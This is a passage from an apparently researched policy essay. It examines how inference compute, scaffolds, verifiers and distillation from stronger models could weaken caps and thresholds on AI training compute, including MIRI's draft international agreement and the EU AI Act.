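The rates don't account for how many questions a model has to answer, which helped determine whether extra inference was worthwhile in Snell and colleagues' comparison. Villalobos and Atkinson consider a service with 300 million users, each requesting 1,000 tokens a day. Over a year, inference would use about ten times as much compute as training an efficient model the size of GPT-3. If the developer cut training compute to a tenth and used ten times as much compute for inference, total compute would rise about ninefold. For someone with only a few questions, the same change would save 90% of the training compute and add very little inference compute.

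Prices also fall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a fourteenfold increase in cost in less than eight months. His estimate is very uncertain, because a weighted average gave a factor of 32,000 a year with all the score levels and 27 without the lowest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of a given level of performance falls exponentially. These trends include improvements in the models, so they don't measure the price of inference compute alone.

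The rates also leave out waiting time. A chain of thought that is 14 times as long takes roughly 14 times as long to write, so a two-minute wait becomes almost half an hour. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but they don't suit every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a token budget among parallel attempts worked best on medical and expert-knowledge questions and worst on tasks such as software repair, where an agent's earlier actions change what it has to work with later.

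Some tasks have no exchange rate because the smaller model cannot do them, however much inference compute it uses. This seemed to be true of the Pythia models on CodeContests. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a related result in a simplified mathematical model, where the advantage of extra inference over extra training shrinks as tasks become harder.

An average score can hide this limit. Suppose a large model solves 70% of the questions on a test, including some of the hardest, with one attempt at each. A small model might also reach 70% by using more inference to solve nearly all the easier questions, while failing every hard one. The two models would lie on the same curve of equal capability despite this difference.

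## What a cap on training compute does to the gains

Since enhancements can replace some training compute, a legal limit on training compute restrains capability less than it appears to. Most laws that mention training compute, though, use it to decide which models or developers have extra duties, rather than limiting it.

### Thresholds and caps

The EU AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a company's revenue, to decide who must follow its transparency rules. Both figures come from Ord (October 2025), and Caparelli Piochi's 2026 conference poster, *The Inference Gap*, gives the same EU figure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025)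 proposes a treaty that would subject models above a threshold to audits and close oversight.

A cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of such a cap. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines a cap with supervision of smaller runs.

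| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit on post-training applies mainly to models that predate the agreement, because the draft counts any further training of them as post-training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats all these limits unchanged. A run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

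A cap on training compute can forbid a model that falls below a regulatory threshold. Caparelli Piochi notes that DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well below the EU threshold. This is a gap in the EU rules, as he says, but a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden the model.

### Whether limiting the model limits the gains

A cap on training compute arguably also limits what enhancements can add, because it limits the base model and their gains depend on the base model.

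A cap on training compute limits new base models, at least for a time. But it limits their capability less strictly than their compute, because capability also depends on data, training method and model size.

Gains also depend on the base model. Chain of thought lowered the smallest PaLM model's score on GSM8K, and the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts. But a weaker model does not always gain less. Bellam's code-search tools helped small models most, and Roberts and colleagues found that models trained with equal compute gained very different amounts from sampling.

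The conclusion therefore holds only weakly. There are limits to what enhancements can make a capped model do, but they can still add a great deal. This table shows gains for three models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute figure for gpt-oss-20b is the estimate Ruiloba Portilla uses, and the other two come from the rule of six.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Enhancement | Result |
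|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | High reasoning effort instead of low | SWE-bench Verified: 37.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 8.6 × 10²³ | Thinking mode | AIME 2025: 19.1% → 65.6% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 10,000 samples instead of 100, with a perfect verifier | MATH: 82.9% → 98.4% |

The Qwen3 model learned to reason from larger models that took about 5 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a developer who had always worked under the cap might not have matched its result.

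Training the larger gpt-oss model took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap falls between the two models. Longer reasoning narrowed the larger model's lead on SWE-bench Verified from 10.5 points to 1.7, but widened its lead on Humanity's Last Exam from 1.0 point to 4.0. For people willing to wait for longer reasoning, such a cap would therefore have withheld very little ability to repair software, but more of the ability to answer expert questions.

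### The lead and the level

A simple formula separates two effects of a cap: how far permitted models fall behind forbidden ones, and how capable the permitted models can become. Let C be a model's training compute, and suppose an enhancement improves the model as much as multiplying C by kCᵃ would. The enhanced model then has an effective compute of

C × kCᵃ = kC¹⁺ᵃ

In this illustration, a model trained exactly at the cap gains a factor of 10 from the enhancement. The enhancement complements scale if a is positive, because larger models gain more from it, and substitutes for scale if a is negative. When both models use the enhancement, a model with 100 times the capped compute leads the capped model by a factor of 100¹⁺ᵃ.

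| a | Factor for the capped model | Factor for the larger model | Larger model's lead in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 32 | 316 times |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 times |
| −0.25 | 10 | 3.2 | 32 times |

If the enhancement is a complement, meaning it helps larger models more, a cap keeps permitted models further behind. In every row, though, the enhancement makes the capped model perform like one trained with ten times the permitted compute. A cap is still useful if the enhancement is a substitute, meaning it helps smaller models more, because the larger model keeps some lead unless a falls to −1.

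Published results give only a rough estimate of a. In the earlier estimates for chain of thought on GSM8K, the factor rose from 60 to 190 between the two larger PaLM models, which implies an a of about 0.5. For Bellam's tools, the factor fell from 2.5 to 1.4 between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which implies about −0.2. The PaLM factors come from a long extrapolation, and the Qwen3 factors rose and fell between those two sizes. The value of a is also unlikely to stay constant, because many enhancements help most at an intermediate level of capability.

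### How far inference can carry a capped model

Ord gives an example of how inference could weaken a training threshold. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute would then replace 0.75 orders of magnitude of training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla wrote his analysis partly in reply to Ord, but his exchange rate is almost the same. At his rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, 10,000 times as much inference would raise the model in Ord's example to the level of one trained with about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They disagree about whether the rate can hold over such a large increase in inference.

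Ruiloba Portilla argues that extra inference compute can't make up for a cap on training compute, because performance reaches a plateau. He examined GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped models by the half-year of their release and found diminishing returns to extra tokens in every group. Models with more training compute generally scored higher at a given token budget. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful but should allow for what inference can add.

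Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau, but notes that developers keep finding ways to use more compute before reaching one. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as its small reasoning model o1-mini. In Ruiloba Portilla's own data, the best-scoring models have generally used more tokens over time. The height of a plateau therefore depends on known methods as well as on the model, and a cap on training does not stop those methods from improving.

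His curves also may not show the true limits. Each point averages the ten best results at a given token budget, so a curve may flatten because few developers had built models for very long reasoning. He also left out repeated sampling with a verifier, which can help small models a great deal.

Average scores may matter less for some kinds of misuse. Ord suggests that someone could increase inference 100,000-fold for a few important tasks, which would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users. A person seeking information about a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers, so a cap would restrain that person less than a mass-market service.

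Ord still does not recommend abandoning training thresholds, because heavily trained models can also use more inference and are likely to remain the most capable. One option he suggests is keeping the usual threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP but lowering it to about 10²⁴ for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. He adds that this would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main advantage.

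### Scaffolds around a frozen model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules centred on the model are becoming less effective because more of the progress comes from outside the model. They group these gains by source into inference, systems such as scaffolds, and restricted assets such as classified data. A cap on training compute barely affects the last kind, which depends on who holds the data.

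They expect basic tools and prompts to add less as models improve, and complex systems with many steps and tools to add more. In the formula above, a would be negative for the basic tools and positive for the complex systems. Their evidence consists of examples, such as Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They do not compare one scaffold across several models. Hu and colleagues' experiments support their prediction on ProgramBench, where only the newest models consistently gained from a fuller scaffold, but not on software repair, where the gain mostly shrank.

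If Goemans and colleagues are right, a cap would hold back complex scaffolds more than simple ones, because the models that could make the best use of them would be illegal to train. They also point out that a scaffold's design spreads freely once people know it. Anyone could then try it on whatever models remained available.

Some researchers think a frozen model limits how far its scaffold can improve it. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) consider an agent that keeps revising its work, with quality measured from 0 to 1. If the first draft scores 0.4, all later improvements together can add at most 0.6, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. They then assume that each set of weights has a ceiling, the highest quality the model can reach with any scaffold it could build for itself. Under this assumption, rewriting the scaffold can bring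 the agent closer to the ceiling, but only changing the model can raise the ceiling.

The proof does not establish how high the ceiling is. If a permitted model's ceiling on a dangerous task is close to 1, the cap gives little protection. The proof also assumes that a ceiling exists and depends on the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and add to its scaffold one step at a time, but they have not run it.

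Their assumption also covers only scaffolds that the model builds itself. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini scored 68% with its own scaffolds and 88% with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5, so outside help can raise a model above what it achieves alone. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues do cite one result that fits their theory. Xue and Yang (2026) let a model design its own improvement process, which beat more rigid methods when the model was strong and lost to them when it was of medium strength.

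Adding agents does not remove the ceiling either. On any one task, choosing the best of several agents' answers cannot beat what the best agent could produce alone. A majority vote might do better across many tasks, but only if the agents fail on different ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents, all using Claude models, on 55 software problems, and the majority failed on 23 of them. Agents built on more varied models might have shared fewer failures.

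### Models that already exist

A cap applies to future training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI estimates that about 30 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft agreement would let people keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall published weights.

Existing models would therefore have the large leads shown in the illustration. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement would remain far ahead of any new model that developers could legally train. In the early years, the most capable systems available would be enhanced versions of old models. The cap would stop developers from training a stronger base model, but it would not limit the gains from enhancement, because people could keep improving scaffolds for the models they had.

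The limit on post-training would prevent some upgrades to old models. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Reasoning training added about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of that amount and six times the limit. Smaller additions would remain legal, and the first stages of reasoning training may be the most productive.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too. In August 2025, over a year ago, they thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of greatly advancing the creation of superintelligence. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have since cited Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. Writing code under human direction is only part of AI research, but the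 assumption that existing models are safe to leave running needs to be checked again.

### More capability from the same training compute

A fixed cap also permits more capable models over time, as training methods and data improve. Estimates of the speed vary widely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, and MIRI estimates a factor of about 60 for catching up with existing capabilities. The table shows what each rate would mean if it continued.

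| Yearly improvement | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match after two years | Time until it matched a 10²⁶ FLOP run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1 years |

The estimates do not all measure the same thing. Developers who are behind can catch up partly by copying the leaders' methods and training on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is probably easier than reaching a new level first. If a cap stopped the leaders from advancing, the faster rate of catch-up would probably fall once the others had learned what the leaders already knew.

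The draft agreement tries to stop this progress by restricting research and by allowing only listed techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP. But MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after its proposal, and methods would keep improving until then. The cap would by then permit models equivalent to 3 to 9 times the original compute if methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, or 60 to 3,600 times if they improved by a factor of 60 a year.

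### Verifiers and help from stronger models

A cap on training compute limits small models least on tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model scores 98.4% on MATH with a perfect verifier, but 41.4% without one. A better verifier could therefore improve a model under the cap a lot without any training of the model itself, though it would help less on tasks that depend on judgement.

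Developers could also still use stronger models to improve weaker ones under a cap, because the stronger models would still exist. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-R1's solutions would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the training compute at which the draft agreement starts to require approval.

If the cap worked as intended, this help would eventually run out, since no stronger teacher models would appear. But the existing ones could keep writing scaffolds, instructions and solutions for years.

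### Lower caps and safety margins

A government could set the cap lower to allow for enhancements. If an enhancement is worth a factor of G at the original cap, the new cap must be the original divided by

G^(1/(1 + a))

The table shows how low the cap would have to be for a newly trained model with the enhancement to perform no better than an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Enhancement's value at 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap if a = 0.25 | Cap if a = 0 | Cap if a = −0.25 |
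|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10²² | 10²² | 2.2 × 10²¹ |

If a technique that substitutes for scale and one that complements it have the same value at 10²⁴ FLOP, the substitute requires a lower cap, because its value rises as the permitted models get smaller.

The draft agreement already has a safety margin. MIRI says nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and it set the limit well below the compute of leading models, which it did not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a factor of 100 below the compute of the largest runs of early 2025. If training improved threefold each year, two years would use up a factor of 9, and a new enhancement worth a factor of 10 would use up almost all the rest.

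If the judgement that leading models are safe already accounted for existing enhancements, this calculation should include only new ones. If that judgement rested on tests with short reasoning and a simple scaffold, the real margin was smaller from the start. MIRI lists inference among the weaknesses of compute limits, but its reasons for choosing 10²⁴ FLOP include no specific allowance for it. Ruiloba Portilla says that how much to allow is still an open question.

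A lower cap would forbid many useful models that pose little danger. For example, a cap of 10²² FLOP would ban new models trained with more than about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute, unless the authorities granted an exception.

A cap of 10²² FLOP would also be much harder to enforce. The draft agreement would let people keep clusters equivalent to up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²². To keep the two-year delay with the lower cap, the authorities would have to monitor any machine more powerful than about a sixth of an H100. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the rule would cover some home computers. Even with the lower cap, existing models would remain in use.

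### Limits on inference

Controls on inference could apply to both old and new models. The mildest would require developers to disclose more. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they offer, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget and at smaller ones, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. These measures work best when a company runs the model on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any budget, and the developer cannot record how they use the model.

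A hard limit would need control over chips, and inference takes few of them. A 10,000-token answer from gpt-oss-20b takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, since the model uses 3.6 billion parameters per token. Ten thousand times as much inference takes 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in about 45 seconds at their rated speed, or in about 75 minutes at 1% of that speed. The clusters that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored could therefore run the extra inference in Ord's example, at least for a few tasks at a time.

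Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could reliably find clusters much smaller than 100 chips. Ord adds that inference doesn't need large, centralised data centres, so operators can spread it across many locations.

Some controls on training would deliberately leave inference unrestricted. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, because training needs far more communication between them than inference does. Inspectors could then let a data centre run existing models while preventing it from training new ones. To limit harmful inference there, they would also have to examine users' requests or the agents' actions, which would cause a much greater loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

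Governments could also restrict research into better enhancements. The draft agreement's list of restricted research includes methods for training general-purpose models but not scaffolds or prompts. Its accompanying notes say the restrictions would also have to cover advances in inference algorithms. Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban covers a better scaffold for a coding agent.

Such a ban would be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues expect restrictions on training research to be workable partly because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies. They put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions, and many of them could build a scaffold. Existing models can write scaffolds too. A broad ban would also cover much ordinary software development.

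The draft agreement allows its limits to change. A technical body would test new models, and its head could tighten a threshold immediately for up to 30 days before the governing council had to approve the change. This would help with enhancements only if the tests used strong scaffolds and large inference budgets. Goemans and colleagues doubt that testers can anticipate everything users will build, and recommend asking what a person with given resources could achieve with the model in a given time. Testers would have to repeat that assessment as scaffolds improved, even if a model's weights had not changed.
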